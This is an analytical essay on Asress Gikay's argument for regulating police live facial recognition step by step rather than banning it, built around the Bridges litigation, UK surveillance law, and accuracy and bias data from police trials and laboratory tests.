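# Asress Adimi Gikay's case for regulating police live facial recognition step by step

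## Police live facial recognition and the Bridges case

Asress Adimi Gikay is a senior lecturer at Brunel University London who works on law and artificial intelligence. Live facial recognition (LFR) software compares the faces of passers-by, as cameras film them, with a list of people the police are looking for. In *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, an article in the November issue of the *Cambridge Law Journal*, Gikay (2023) argued against a ban on LFR and said that police should be able to use it in public under existing law, which should change gradually as evidence of actual harm appears. Much of the argument depends on *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, the first lawsuit in which a British court ruled on whether police may use LFR this way.

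### How the system works

In the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the judges broke the process into six steps, which Gikay takes over:

1. Existing image. Police compile a watchlist, the set of images against which the deployment will compare faces, and the software converts each face on it into numbers.
2. Image acquisition. A camera on a van or a pole films people as they walk past.
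3. Face detection. The software finds the human faces in the footage and isolates each one.
4. Feature extraction. It measures each face and produces a biometric template, a numerical description unique to that image.
5. Comparison. It sets the template against those on the watchlist.
6. Matching. It gives each pair a similarity score, and a score above a fixed threshold produces an alert.

The police can adjust the threshold. Lowering it means the system misses fewer wanted people but produces more false alerts. South Wales Police set itself a limit of one false alert in 1,000. If that means one per 1,000 faces scanned, the limit would have allowed about 21 false alerts at a rugby international in November 2017, where the system scanned roughly 21,500 faces.

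When the system issues an alert, the police officer operating it compares the two images and takes no action if they seem to show different people. If the operator thinks they match, nearby officers look for themselves before approaching anyone. Gikay notes that under the later procedures of both South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police, the officer on the street has the authority to decide whether to engage. These checks matter because most alerts in the early trials were wrong. Of 290 alerts that South Wales Police reviewed from roughly a year of deployments up to June 2018, 208 were false. The system immediately deletes the templates of people who don't trigger an alert, though the force keeps the ordinary camera footage for 31 days.

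Gikay distinguishes LFR by its instant matching, use of biometric data and mass scale. In retrospective facial recognition, police search stored images after the event, and an investigator can take time over a result. With LFR, an operator and an officer may have to decide quickly, so they could stop the wrong person. A photograph alone is not biometric data in law, but it becomes so once software extracts measurements that identify one individual, and stricter legal conditions then apply. The South Wales system could scan 50 faces a second and may have scanned 500,000 faces over about 50 deployments, the overwhelming majority belonging to people who were not suspected of anything.

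### Two days in Cardiff

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, brought his claim with support from the campaign group Liberty. At the time, South Wales Police was leading the national trials of LFR with Home Office funding.

On 21 December 2017 the force parked a marked van in Queen Street, a busy shopping area, and ran the system from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. The watchlists held 919 people: one suspected of a serious crime, 382 wanted on warrants, and 536 others, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. The system raised ten alerts, eight of them correct, and officers made two arrests. Bridges said he passed within about ten feet of the van and saw no sign or other warning before he was close to it.

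Bridges encountered the cameras again on 27 March 2018, at a protest outside a defence exhibition. People involved in earlier protests there had caused damage and made hoax bomb calls, and the police put six people arrested the previous year on a watchlist, along with 347 people wanted on warrants and 161 suspects. The system produced one alert, which correctly identified a woman convicted of making a false bomb report at the previous year's event. Officers told the commander she was there but took no further action.

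Nobody could check whether the software had processed Bridges's face, but the police accepted that the cameras had recorded him, so that the courts could rule on the law before forces adopted LFR nationally. Bridges relied on the right to private life, data protection law and public bodies' duty to consider equality.

### The Article 8 test and the first judgment

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and the Human Rights Act 1998 requires British public authorities to respect it. A court first asks, under Article 8(1), whether the authority has interfered with private life. South Wales Police argued that people in a street expect cameras and that the software discards their data almost immediately. Two High Court judges, sitting as a Divisional Court, rejected that argument in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019). They held that a facial template, like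 a fingerprint, identifies a person precisely, and that capturing one even momentarily interferes with private life. The appeal proceeded on that basis.

An interference can still be lawful under Article 8(2), but it has to meet three conditions. It must be in accordance with the law. That means it has some basis in domestic law, and that the rules are accessible (published and comprehensible) and foreseeable in their effects, with enough limits on official discretion to prevent arbitrary use. The rules need not be in an Act of Parliament. Codes and published local policies count, provided they operate within a framework of law and someone can enforce them. The interference must also pursue a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime, which nobody disputed here. Finally, it must be necessary in a democratic society, which British courts examine as proportionality, through four questions:

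- Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
- Is the measure rationally connected to it?
- Could a less intrusive measure have been used without unacceptably compromising the objective?
- Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual and the community?

The European Court of Human Rights traditionally considers these conditions in order and does not assess proportionality if a measure fails the first, according to *Lawfulness and Police Use of Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume.

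The High Court found all three conditions met. The police had a common law power to gather information for preventing and detecting crime, and the judges thought LFR "no more intrusive than the use of CCTV in the streets". They found that three layers of rules sufficiently limited that power: the Data Protection Act 2018, the government's Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, and the force's own policies. In their view, legislation did not have to specify which offences could put someone on a watchlist. On proportionality, the judges stressed that both deployments were open, short and confined to a small area, and that nobody was wrongly arrested. The trial had also led to arrests or other disposals in 37 cases where existing methods had failed to locate the person. The Divisional Court's *Press Summary* (2019) records that Bridges lost on every ground.

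### Why the appeal succeeded

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed that result on three of the five grounds. The judges began from a principle both sides accepted, that a more intrusive measure needs a more precise law. They placed LFR between two earlier cases, one about the indefinite retention of fingerprints and DNA from people without convictions and the other about police records of a campaigner's attendance at public protests. They said LFR was more serious than ordinary photography or CCTV because it was new and automated, relied on data that Parliament had classed as sensitive, and was aimed at crowds of people in whom the police had no interest.

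By that standard, the rules left individual officers too much discretion over "who" and "where". The force's privacy assessment allowed a watchlist to include suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people, and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges accepted the first three categories as objective, but the fourth could cover anyone of interest to the police. A later assessment omitted that category, but this did not help the force's case. On location, counsel for the police could not point to anything specifying where cameras could go. One document recorded that the force had used LFR at all types of event, from large concerts and sports fixtures to indoor arenas. The judges read this as a description of past practice, not a rule, and it did not require, for example, reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be there.

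The ruling against the police was narrow. The Court of Appeal did not say that the police needed an Act of Parliament. It declined to design new policies, left open whether the missing rules should be national or local, and suggested that the Home Secretary might amend the existing code for consistency. It also refused to consider the possibility of police connecting LFR to the country's CCTV network, because that had not happened. *Lawfulness and Police Use of Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom* criticises the case law behind this approach. The European Court had developed six minimum safeguards for secret surveillance, including limits on the offences, the people covered and the duration. More recently, it has required less where it considers an interference less intrusive. According to the chapter, both Bridges judgments use the same reasoning.

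The data protection ground succeeded because the first ground had. Section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018 requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing, setting out the risks to people's rights and the measures to address them. South Wales Police had written one, and the judges thought some criticisms of it unfair. But the force had wrongly assumed that its use of LFR complied with Article 8, so it had not properly assessed the risks or dealt with the excessive discretion. A separate complaint about the force's policy document on sensitive data failed.

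A separate ground concerned the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which obliges public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges complained that the force had never found out whether the software was biased, though he did not allege that it was. The High Court had seen "an air of unreality" in that argument, since there was no firm evidence of bias and an officer checked every alert. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the duty is meant to make an authority look for problems it might otherwise miss. It also thought the officer's check did not answer the complaint, since people misidentify strangers too, and criminal courts warn juries about this.

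A constable in the force reviewed the 290 alerts and found that 66% of those for men were false, against 82% for women. Some of the false alerts for women involved two people on the watchlist with unusually generic faces. Of all the false alerts, 98.5% concerned people he classed as white north European, almost the same share as among the true ones. He saw no bias, but he had counted only people who triggered an alert. To compare error rates, he also needed to know how many men and women, and how many people of each ethnicity, had walked past without triggering one. The system had deleted that information to protect their privacy. The manufacturer said its training images were balanced but, for commercial reasons, would not release the details. The judges accepted that this might be understandable, but said the duty belonged to the police, who could not delegate it.

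Bridges lost on proportionality. The Court of Appeal did not need to decide the point, because it had already found that the use of LFR was not in accordance with the law, but it had heard full argument and decided it anyway. Bridges's counsel said that the High Court should have weighed the effect on everyone the cameras scanned. The Court of Appeal replied that Bridges had complained about the use of LFR against him on two occasions, and that the effect on each other passer-by was equally negligible. Adding those effects together was not "a question of simple multiplication". The court accepted that it might be right to count everyone affected in a challenge to a general policy. Counsel had also not argued on appeal that a less intrusive method was available. The finding is therefore rather weak authority on routine use across a city, though it is good authority on the two daytime deployments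 in Cardiff.

### What police changed

The court granted declarations that the force had acted unlawfully, the only remedy the parties considered necessary. It did not prohibit LFR, and Gikay records a further South Wales deployment in 2022. By the summer of 2023, the force had a new standard operating procedure for overt use, which is use that the police tell the public about. The Metropolitan Police had its own procedure, with an equality assessment that provided for suspending a deployment if the system performed poorly and for investigating false alerts afterwards. The National Physical Laboratory had also tested the software both forces used, collecting its own data alongside their deployments. Gikay reports that the software performed worst on Black women's faces, but that the differences between groups were not statistically significant. This testing was much closer to what the equality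 duty required than the earlier count of alerts.

The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for forces in England and Wales, published national guidance on 22 March 2022. Its consultation, announced in *Police use of live facial recognition technology* (2021), had run until late June 2021. The guidance addresses both of the court's questions. Under the College's *Watchlist* (2022), an authorising officer should approve the criteria for each watchlist, which must serve a particular operation or a defined policing objective. Forces should base the list on intelligence, keep to the categories in their own published policies, and review it before every deployment. The College's *Live facial recognition* treats camera placement as part of what makes a deployment lawful and sets out considerations for choosing locations. Bridges had complained about a lack of time to avoid the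 cameras, and the College's *Where* says signs should give people that time.

The guidance's answer to "who" remained fairly broad. Jacques (2022) reported in *‘Clear and comprehensive’ guidance on LFR should be commended despite concerns* that Fraser Sampson, then the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the guidance overall but called its provision for finding potential witnesses, as well as suspects, a "somewhat sinister development". The categories still depended on each force's own policy, and the High Court again considered whether such a policy limits discretion enough in the Thompson and Carlo case, decided in April 2026.

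## Gikay's argument for incremental regulation

South Wales Police lost the Bridges appeal under laws that were already in force, and Gikay takes this as evidence that those laws work. He examines privacy, data protection, equality and civil liability law and finds no need for comprehensive reform. The laws have some gaps, but he thinks local policies, codes and secondary legislation (rules made under an Act of Parliament) can fill them.

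He also thinks LFR is too useful to give up. South Wales Police made 15 arrests in 13 deployments in 2017. The Metropolitan Police made nine, or possibly fewer, in nine deployments between February 2020 and July 2022, as the force recorded arrests together with other outcomes. He had no British data on finding missing children, so he cited an Indian case in which police used retrospective facial recognition.

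### What existing law covers

Article 8 requires any interference with private life to have a clear legal basis and be proportionate. Gikay sees nothing in LFR that makes this test less effective. He argues that police could not install permanent cameras and switch them on at will, because a court might well find that disproportionate. This is a prediction, since the Court of Appeal refused to discuss a connected national network. He is less confident about protest and free expression, which privacy law alone may not protect.

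The article is inconsistent about what the appeal decided. In the introduction, Gikay writes that the High Court thought LFR required no new laws and that the Court of Appeal disagreed. Ten pages later, he writes that the Court of Appeal accepted the High Court's account of the existing framework of statute, codes and local policies. Both statements have some support in the judgment. The Court of Appeal objected to the content of the codes and policies, not to their use, so the police needed new rules but not necessarily a new statute. The later passage is closer to this, and the case for incrementalism depends on it, because adjusting policies would not have been enough if the court had demanded an Act of Parliament.

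Gikay lists three conditions for processing biometric data under data protection law: a basis in law, necessity for a legal function and for reasons of substantial public interest, and an up-to-date policy document. He thinks police will usually meet the first two easily, and concludes that Bridges exposed no gap. But the Data Protection Act 2018 also requires such processing to be "strictly necessary" for law enforcement. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, argued that the South Wales deployments did not meet this standard. The Court of Appeal declined to consider the argument because it fell outside the grounds of appeal.

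The equality ruling fits his reading better. Gikay calls the South Wales force's efforts "commendable" and takes their falling short as a sign that the existing duty is strict. He thinks the Metropolitan Police's later assessment probably meets the duty, though he wants forces to consult the public more widely.

Gikay's survey is weakest on compensation. The UK has no general tort of invading privacy, so claimants sue for misuse of private information. They must show a reasonable expectation of privacy, which the court then weighs against the defendant's freedom of expression. Most cases have involved newspapers and broadcasters that published something. Gikay found no precedent for compensating someone whose information had merely been collected, analysed and stored, and he admits that a claim like Bridges's would probably fail unless the information had been disclosed.

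Gikay sees two ways for courts to extend the tort. First, it grew out of breach of confidence, which covers the use of confidential information as well as its disclosure. Second, in *Imerman v Tchenguiz* (2010), Lord Neuberger held that someone could breach confidence just by secretly obtaining information they knew another person reasonably expected to keep private. This second argument would help someone whom police scan covertly more than someone who walks past a marked van.

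The Human Rights Act offers another route, since it allows damages without any disclosure if a court thinks they are needed to give the claimant just satisfaction. Data protection claims are harder because the Supreme Court held in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) that claimants must prove material damage or distress, not just loss of control over their personal data. Someone wrongly detained after a false alert could sue in negligence. Gikay replies that the difficulties with data protection claims are not unique to LFR. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants a special LFR statute, but most passers-by would still have little prospect of compensation. He suggests that people in Bridges's position may not have suffered a harm that deserves compensation.

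Bridges also shows how slowly the existing law can work. The judgment came more than two and a half years after the first deployment the claimant complained about, even though a campaign group supported him.

### The theory and its four ingredients

Gikay defines incrementalism as the gradual and continuous adjustment of existing law in response to risks and evidence of actual harm. He says earlier writers used the idea without setting out its components or limits. Lawrence Cunningham and David Zaring argued that small adjustments were a better response to the 2008 financial crisis than sweeping reform. Robert Glicksman and Sidney Shapiro studied American environmental regulation, in which regulators extended deadlines or waived obligations after assessing actual harm. Antonio Franco and colleagues asked whether the EU could extend its existing legislation to nanomaterials, and concluded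 that it could with the necessary amendments.

The environmental example supports Gikay's argument less than he suggests. Adjustment there often meant relaxing strict rules, since a regulator can only waive an obligation that already exists, whereas critics of LFR complain that there are too few rules.

Gikay's most detailed example is American consumer credit. The EU and the UK prohibit certain decisions made solely by computer and require lenders to disclose information about automated decisions. The US has no equivalent law, so regulators apply decades-old statutes. One worry was that algorithms would use ZIP codes as a proxy for race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention ZIP codes, but the Federal Trade Commission warned that lenders who used them could face a challenge under it. Hudson City Savings Bank paid over $27 million to settle claims that it had excluded mostly Black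 and Hispanic areas from lending. In 2017, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined Conduent Business Services $1.1 million because its automated reporting had put errors in more than a million consumers' files.

Those agencies were enforcing Acts of Congress, and companies that broke those laws had to pay. The Surveillance Camera Code is much weaker. Chief constables must have regard to it, but the Court of Appeal noted that breaching it does not in itself make anyone liable and that the commissioner responsible for it has no enforcement powers. The Information Commissioner does have enforcement powers. Gikay's conclusion is broader than the credit example supports. The example shows that old law can cover new technology when a regulator with real powers applies it.

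He gives the theory four ingredients:

1. Sectoralism. Policing should have its own rules and a regulator with expertise in it. He thinks a single AI regulator would be inefficient, and that if an industry captured it, the damage would spread across every sector.
2. Reliance on existing law. Courts and regulators first try to interpret current law to cover the new problem, and issue guidance if interpretation is not enough.
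3. Evidence of actual harm. A false alert matters little if the operator dismisses it. He would look at how often officers stop the wrong person, and at how they treat that person.
4. Flexibility. The government should prefer rules it can change quickly to Acts of Parliament.

The model for much of this was a 2023 British government White Paper, which asked existing regulators to apply five general principles, such as fairness and accountability, in their own sectors. Gikay approves of this approach but thinks it would be a mistake to leave regulators without a statutory duty for long.

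Gikay would accept a new statute only if smaller steps failed to provide meaningful protection and the risks were "realistically proven to materialise". This puts the burden of proof on people who want legislation, but Article 8 also puts a burden on the police. In Bridges, the High Court suggested that the legal framework would need periodic review as the technology developed, which is close to incrementalism. The Court of Appeal found this "a little curious", because an interference either is in accordance with the law or is not, and police trials are not exempt. Police can improve their rules as they learn, but the rules must be adequate from the first deployment.

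### Limits on watchlists and locations

The first of Gikay's four adjustments is a national rule for watchlists. After Bridges, South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police adopted similar closed lists of who could be put on a watchlist. These cover people wanted by the courts, suspects, people whose presence would breach bail or other conditions, missing people at increased risk, people who might harm themselves or others, and certain victims, witnesses and close associates. However, a close associate of a victim could apparently be on a watchlist in Cardiff but not in London. Gikay considers this difference arbitrary in theory, though unimportant in practice.

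He thinks these lists settle which kinds of people police can look for, but they set no minimum seriousness for the offence. In a blog post that November, Gikay acknowledged that police could use LFR for any crime, but he would reserve it for serious and high-priority ones. Using it for petty offences may be disproportionate and could encourage forces to pursue many easy cases instead of murder, human trafficking or money laundering.

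Gikay does not say in the article where the line should fall. The European Commission's original proposal for the EU AI Act set it at offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Gikay calls this stricter than British practice but does not adopt it, and his own rule would include an exception to give police flexibility. If the exception were wide, officers might have about as much discretion over minor crimes as they do now.

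His second adjustment would limit the place, time and context of deployments. He says police should use LFR only for a set period, in places where people have a low expectation of privacy and where those on the watchlist are reasonably likely to be. The Court of Appeal had thought that choosing the watchlist properly might largely determine the location, since police would deploy where they had reason to expect the people on it. Gikay wants extra care around schools and religious institutions, but no broad ban on particular places. South Wales Police had already identified places where people expect more privacy and required a proportionality assessment before deploying there.

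Gikay similarly argues that the law should restrict LFR at protests and other politically significant events, but that police should still assess each case. According to Brunel University's *Do not ban but regulate police use of live facial recognition*, a summary of his article for the magazine *Policing Insight*, he has also suggested guidance that would bar LFR from political events such as protests. A bar would have ruled out the deployment at the Cardiff defence exhibition, for example, while a case-by-case assessment might have allowed it because of the bomb hoaxes the year before.

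Gikay supports neither adjustment with evidence of harm in Britain. He cites no case of a British force misusing LFR against petty offenders or to suppress a protest, and argues from proportionality and from what could go wrong, similar to how campaigners argue for a ban. He says that anticipated harm cannot justify a ban or "a major legal reform", which may leave room for smaller precautions, but elsewhere he requires evidence for legal adjustments in general.

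Gikay also leaves out a safeguard that the Court of Appeal thought important. The court hoped the rules would require, not just describe, the automatic and almost instant deletion of data on people who do not match the watchlist. A code or policy could easily require this.

### The case for covert deployment

The third adjustment concerns transparency. Under the Surveillance Camera Code, people should normally know who is watching them and why. Police place signs outside the area the cameras cover and announce deployments online, unless an announcement would undermine the operation. They also regard these notices as a chance for people to stay away. Gikay thinks the code does not require police to give people, including wanted suspects, that chance. As he reads it, transparency exists so that people can hold the police accountable, which means knowing which force used the cameras, what information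 it collected and where to complain.

Gikay would therefore like forces to give less notice. If they won't because they fear a legal challenge, he proposes that they mainly use LFR covertly to find suspects. They would still use it overtly to find vulnerable people and to prevent crime, especially violence at public events. He thinks neither vulnerable people nor people who go to an event intending violence are likely to avoid the cameras. Visible cameras may also deter crime, but this does little to help police arrest someone for an offence already committed.

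Gikay supports this with figures from eight Metropolitan Police deployments between April and June 2023. The cameras scanned about 97,000 faces, and the system produced five true alerts, which led to two arrests. Eight deployments in 2022 had produced 26 true alerts. He warns that the comparison is "rather inconclusive", because crowd size, watchlist size, the time of deployment and the surroundings could all explain the difference. Only longer studies that account for these factors would provide reliable evidence.

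The figures also do not show that any suspect avoided the cameras. Gikay (2026) later credited LFR with helping police to arrest over 900 wanted people in one year, citing a Metropolitan Police report in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*. That total casts doubt on the idea that growing public awareness was making LFR ineffective, though without the number of faces scanned, it cannot show how many people stayed away. His proposal for covert LFR therefore depends on a plausible guess about how criminals behave, which, by the standard he applies to bans, is weak support for a large increase in secret surveillance.

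Gikay softens the proposal near the end of the article. He says police need not abandon overt LFR, even for catching violent criminals, and presents covert use as good practice.

### Who would authorise it

Gikay's fourth adjustment is judicial approval of covert deployments. He argues that covert LFR in public would be "directed surveillance" under the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*. This is covert surveillance that is carried out for a specific investigation or operation, is likely to obtain private information about someone, and is not an immediate response to events. Covert surveillance inside homes and private vehicles is "intrusive" and needs higher approval.

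This seems right for a short watchlist tied to one investigation. It is less clear for a list like the one in Queen Street, which in effect included every suspect in the force's area. The Home Office's *Covert surveillance and property interference code of practice*, updated in February 2024, distinguishes planned surveillance of particular people from general observation, such as a plain-clothes patrol in a crime hot spot. General observation needs no authorisation under the Act, even when it is covert. A force that successfully classed a broad LFR deployment as general observation would avoid the safeguard.

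For directed surveillance, an officer applies in writing, identifies the subjects where possible, and explains why the surveillance is necessary and proportionate. The application must also cover "collateral intrusion", meaning private information about people who are not the subjects. With LFR, those people would be nearly everyone who walks past. The authorising officer must believe that the surveillance is necessary for a purpose such as preventing or detecting crime, and should not approve it if officers could reasonably obtain the same information by less intrusive means. A written authorisation normally lasts three months and an urgent oral one 72 hours. Under the code of practice, an offence may be too minor to justify any covert method, which fits Gikay's first adjustment. However, the fixed threshold of a six-month maximum sentence applies only to local authorities.

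Gikay writes that a judicial authority must also approve an officer's decision to authorise directed surveillance, and he cites section 32A of the Act. He appears to be wrong about the police, because section 32A applies only to local authority officials and to some decisions by district councils in Northern Ireland, unless a minister extends it by order. The code of practice likewise describes a magistrate's approval as a requirement for local authorities, and gives the example of a police superintendent authorising directed surveillance. Superintendents also normally approve overt LFR. Under these procedures, a force that switched from overt to covert deployment would stop telling the public and would not need a judge's approval.

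The gap would be fairly easy to close with Gikay's incremental approach. A minister could extend section 32A to the police through an order approved by both Houses of Parliament, without a new Act. Gikay also wants an expedited procedure, and approval after the event in urgent cases.

A harder objection is that people cannot challenge surveillance they never learn about. Bridges's counsel made this point to the Court of Appeal and argued that a court's ability to examine proportionality afterwards is not enough. The judges answered that South Wales Police had done all it reasonably could to tell the public. They also distinguished an EU ruling requiring independent review before access to retained communications data, partly because that ruling concerned covert surveillance. The High Court, whose finding on proportionality they upheld, had relied on the deployments being open. Police who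 deployed LFR covertly could not rely on any of these answers.

Judicial approval would answer part of the objection, because a judge could question the plan even if the people affected could not. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the use of these powers, might also find abuses during inspections. But most of the remedies in Gikay's survey of existing law depend on someone knowing enough to sue, as Bridges did because he had come across a marked police van.

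### Standards for developers

Gikay concedes that incrementalism can do much less about how companies build LFR. He expects the law will eventually have to set standards for developers on bias, transparency, explainability, auditing and accountability. His theory assumes there is existing law to adjust, and he thinks there is none for LFR development, so "a major legislative overhaul would be more fitting".

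This concession weakens his claim that equality law needs no reform. The police in Bridges had a duty to look for bias, but the manufacturer would not release details of its training images. A force can refuse to buy software on those terms, but it cannot oblige a company to disclose anything by changing its own deployment policy. By January 2026, Gikay also wanted primary legislation to set the general rules for police use.

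## Responses, the case for a ban and the evidence of harm

Brunel University London titled its press release for the article *Existing laws are enough for live facial recognition in public places*, which leaves out every change Gikay asks for. The text lists some "minor adjustments", such as a national policy against using LFR for minor crimes. It omits the biggest change he proposes, covert deployment with a judge's approval, and his view that LFR developers will eventually need new legislation. As evidence of benefits, it cites 149 retail crime suspects whom the Metropolitan Police identified in October 2023, but the force found them with retrospective facial recognition.

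The trade press followed the release closely. The Court of Appeal had ruled that South Wales Police's local policies were insufficient, but Biometric Update reported in *UK academic argues for local policy updates on live facial recognition* that the court had already found local policies sufficient.

Xavier Tracol, a lawyer at the EU agency Eurojust writing in a personal capacity, cites Gikay's article in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (2025). The citation is in a footnote to the statement that critics mostly object to LFR as a constant and generalised identity check. Tracol doesn't discuss incrementalism there.

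Gikay had taken a different position a year before the article. In *Facial recognition* (2022), he opposed a ban but wanted a statute, with a court or similar body authorising every deployment. He also thought it reasonable to limit LFR to suspects in crimes with a maximum sentence of more than three years. He does not explain in the article why he changed his mind.

Most of the objections below come from people who oppose Gikay's position but weren't responding to him, and several predate his article.

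### The case for a ban

In a blog post about his article, Gikay (2023) noted that 61 MPs and 31 civil society organisations had recently called on British police and companies to stop using LFR immediately. Some opponents want a permanent ban, and others a moratorium until Parliament passes a law. Matthew Ryder, the barrister who led *The Ryder Review* (2022), thought LFR was perhaps the clearest example of why biometric data needs a better legal framework, and wanted police to suspend its use until there was one. Gikay described Ryder's position accurately in the 2023 article, but in January 2026 he called it a "blanket prohibition". By then Gikay wanted primary legislation too, so he and Ryder mainly disagreed about what police could do in the meantime.

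The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) argues that LFR turns people into "walking ID cards", because police check the identity of everyone who passes without suspecting any of them. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, found that the force had left these people out of its proportionality analysis. They contrast this with an LFR scheme at a Manchester shopping centre, from which the local police withdrew in 2018. By their account, it was disproportionate because it would scan so many people to find so few. Gikay wrote in 2022 that the police withdrew because they had not obtained the necessary approvals.

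Gikay replies that deployments are temporary and local, and that human rights law would probably prevent a permanent network. He also argued in 2022 that people already tolerate far more surveillance from CCTV and technology companies, so worrying about LFR is inconsistent. This second reply is weak because, although Londoners may appear on camera 300 times a day, as he says, an ordinary camera doesn't check their identity each time. His own article treats this difference as legally important.

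The first reply has weakened as police use LFR more. The Metropolitan Police scanned an estimated 150,000 faces between February 2020 and July 2022. In 2024, police scanned 4.6 million faces across England and Wales, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a collection of cases in which AI may have caused harm, describes government preparations for a nationwide roll-out. Each deployment might still be short, but people in a large city could encounter LFR regularly.

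Opponents also fear that LFR will discourage protest. Nathalie Smuha and colleagues, whom Gikay cites, warned that police could install permanent cameras and switch them on at any moment. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a man's right to private life by using facial recognition to identify him after a protest, and then to find and arrest him in the Moscow underground. Gikay accepts that Britain cannot ignore such cases, but thinks the rule of law makes the same abuse much less likely there. Tracol is less reassured by court rulings. He points out that police in both Moscow and South Wales continued to use facial recognition after losing in court, though South Wales Police rewrote its rules.

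Privacy International's *Toward Regulation* objects to mass surveillance without adequate laws, and calls for regulation. In 2022, Evani Radiya-Dixit of the University of Cambridge audited police use of facial recognition in London and South Wales and criticised the lack of "robust redress" for people harmed by the technology. Gikay's survey of compensation law supports this criticism, but better remedies would address this problem without a ban.

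### Would a ban prevent useful evidence?

In his 2026 submission, Gikay argued that bans and moratoria prevent police from producing the evidence needed to write good rules, including evidence about bias. He wrote that if the government had listened to opponents, police would not have gained years of experience or carried out two independent audits of the technology's fairness across different groups.

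Gikay is right that only real deployments can show how officers respond to alerts, or whether live facial recognition finds people whom other methods miss. But accuracy can be tested without police stopping anyone. For a 2023 test, the National Physical Laboratory recruited people to walk past police cameras, but kept them off the police watchlists and ran the footage through the software later. Fussey and Murray also mention a trial in Berlin that used a watchlist of volunteers, and American trials in which police did not act on the results.

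Deployments do not automatically produce useful evidence. Fussey and Murray found that the Metropolitan Police had no clear research plan for testing whether LFR helped policing, although finding this out was one of the trial's aims. A moratorium with an exception for research would probably have reduced the available evidence less than Gikay suggests.

### The 42 alerts

Fussey and Murray's study is also the source of the most disputed figures. They observed the last six of the Metropolitan Police's ten trial deployments, which took place in Stratford, Soho and Romford between June 2018 and February 2019. The system produced 46 alerts. They excluded three because officers were not yet in place to respond, and one because it repeated an earlier match of the same person. This left 42:

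| What happened | Alerts |
| --- | --- |
| Officers dismissed the alert | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but failed | 4 |
| Officers stopped the wrong person | 14 |
| Officers stopped the right person | 8 |

The eight correct matches were 19% of all 42 alerts and 36% of the 22 people stopped. Gikay cites both percentages but does not account for the four failed stops, most of which happened because officers lost the person in a crowd.

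The 19% figure is a minimum because it includes only the eight matches that Fussey and Murray describe as "verifiably correct". Nobody checked the identities of another 20 people whom officers dismissed or failed to stop. If all 20 had been correct matches, the figure would be 67%, but this is unrealistic because some of the dismissed alerts had matched people of different sexes or ethnicities.

Big Brother Watch similarly counted false alerts as a share of all alerts when it claimed that police LFR was more than 85% inaccurate between 2016 and 2023. Defenders of LFR prefer to divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera and the system produces ten alerts, eight of them false. 80% of the alerts are false, but only 0.08% of the people scanned have triggered a false alert. The first figure measures how far an officer can trust an alert, and the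 second measures how likely the system is to pick out a passer-by wrongly.

Gikay would rather count wrongful stops, which is reasonable. But 14 of the 22 stops were wrong, and he still calls it "a good result" that police identified eight "wanted criminals". One of the eight was no longer wanted, because the watchlist was out of date. Another claimed that the courts had already dealt with the offence on the watchlist, and police arrested that person for a lesser one. The eight correct matches led to seven arrests. Gikay doesn't say how many wrongful stops would have made the result bad.

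The trials also cast doubt on the officer's check, the safeguard he relies on most. Officers thought 26 alerts were credible enough to act on, but only eight were correct. They did not overrule the system until midway through the third deployment, though they became more willing to do so as they gained experience. In the second Romford deployment, their practice was to intervene when they disagreed about a match. That day, the control room also wrongly rejected an alert, but officers on the street stopped the person anyway and found that the system was right.

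A higher threshold would have prevented many of the errors. The police used the manufacturer's setting of 0.55, on a scale from zero to one. Fussey and Murray list the similarity scores for Soho and Romford, where officers made nine wrongful stops and eight correct ones. A threshold of 0.6 would have prevented eight of the nine wrongful stops, but police would also have missed two of the eight correct matches. The sample is small, but the poor results seem partly due to a setting that police could change.

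### Two laboratory tests

The National Physical Laboratory later tested LFR at that higher threshold. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, used footage from five deployments in London and Cardiff in summer 2022. At 0.6, the system recognised 89% of the people on the test watchlist who walked past. It wrongly matched about one in 6,000 passers-by when the watchlist had 10,000 images, and about one in 60,000 when it had 1,000. Earlier versions of the software had recognised about 72% and wrongly matched one in 1,000 passers-by.

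The finding that Gikay quotes, of no significant differences by sex or ethnicity, is about how often the system recognised people on the watchlist. For a passer-by, the more important question is how often it wrongly matches someone who isn't on the list, and here the answer depended on the threshold:

- At 0.64 and above, nobody in the test group triggered a false alert.
- At 0.6, seven people did, too few to show a significant difference between groups.
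- At 0.58 and 0.56, there were more false alerts, and significantly more Black people triggered them than Asian or white people.

Mansfield therefore recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above where possible. Big Brother Watch said the study confirmed significant race and sex biases that police could reduce by changing their settings. The group was right about race at the lower thresholds, but Mansfield's summary reports no significant difference by sex. The Minderoo Centre, the Cambridge research centre behind Radiya-Dixit's audit, welcomed the substantial improvement in accuracy but said fairness, transparency and accountability still needed work.

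The laboratory has since tested another company's LFR software with the same method. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no significant demographic differences at the higher two of the three thresholds it considered.

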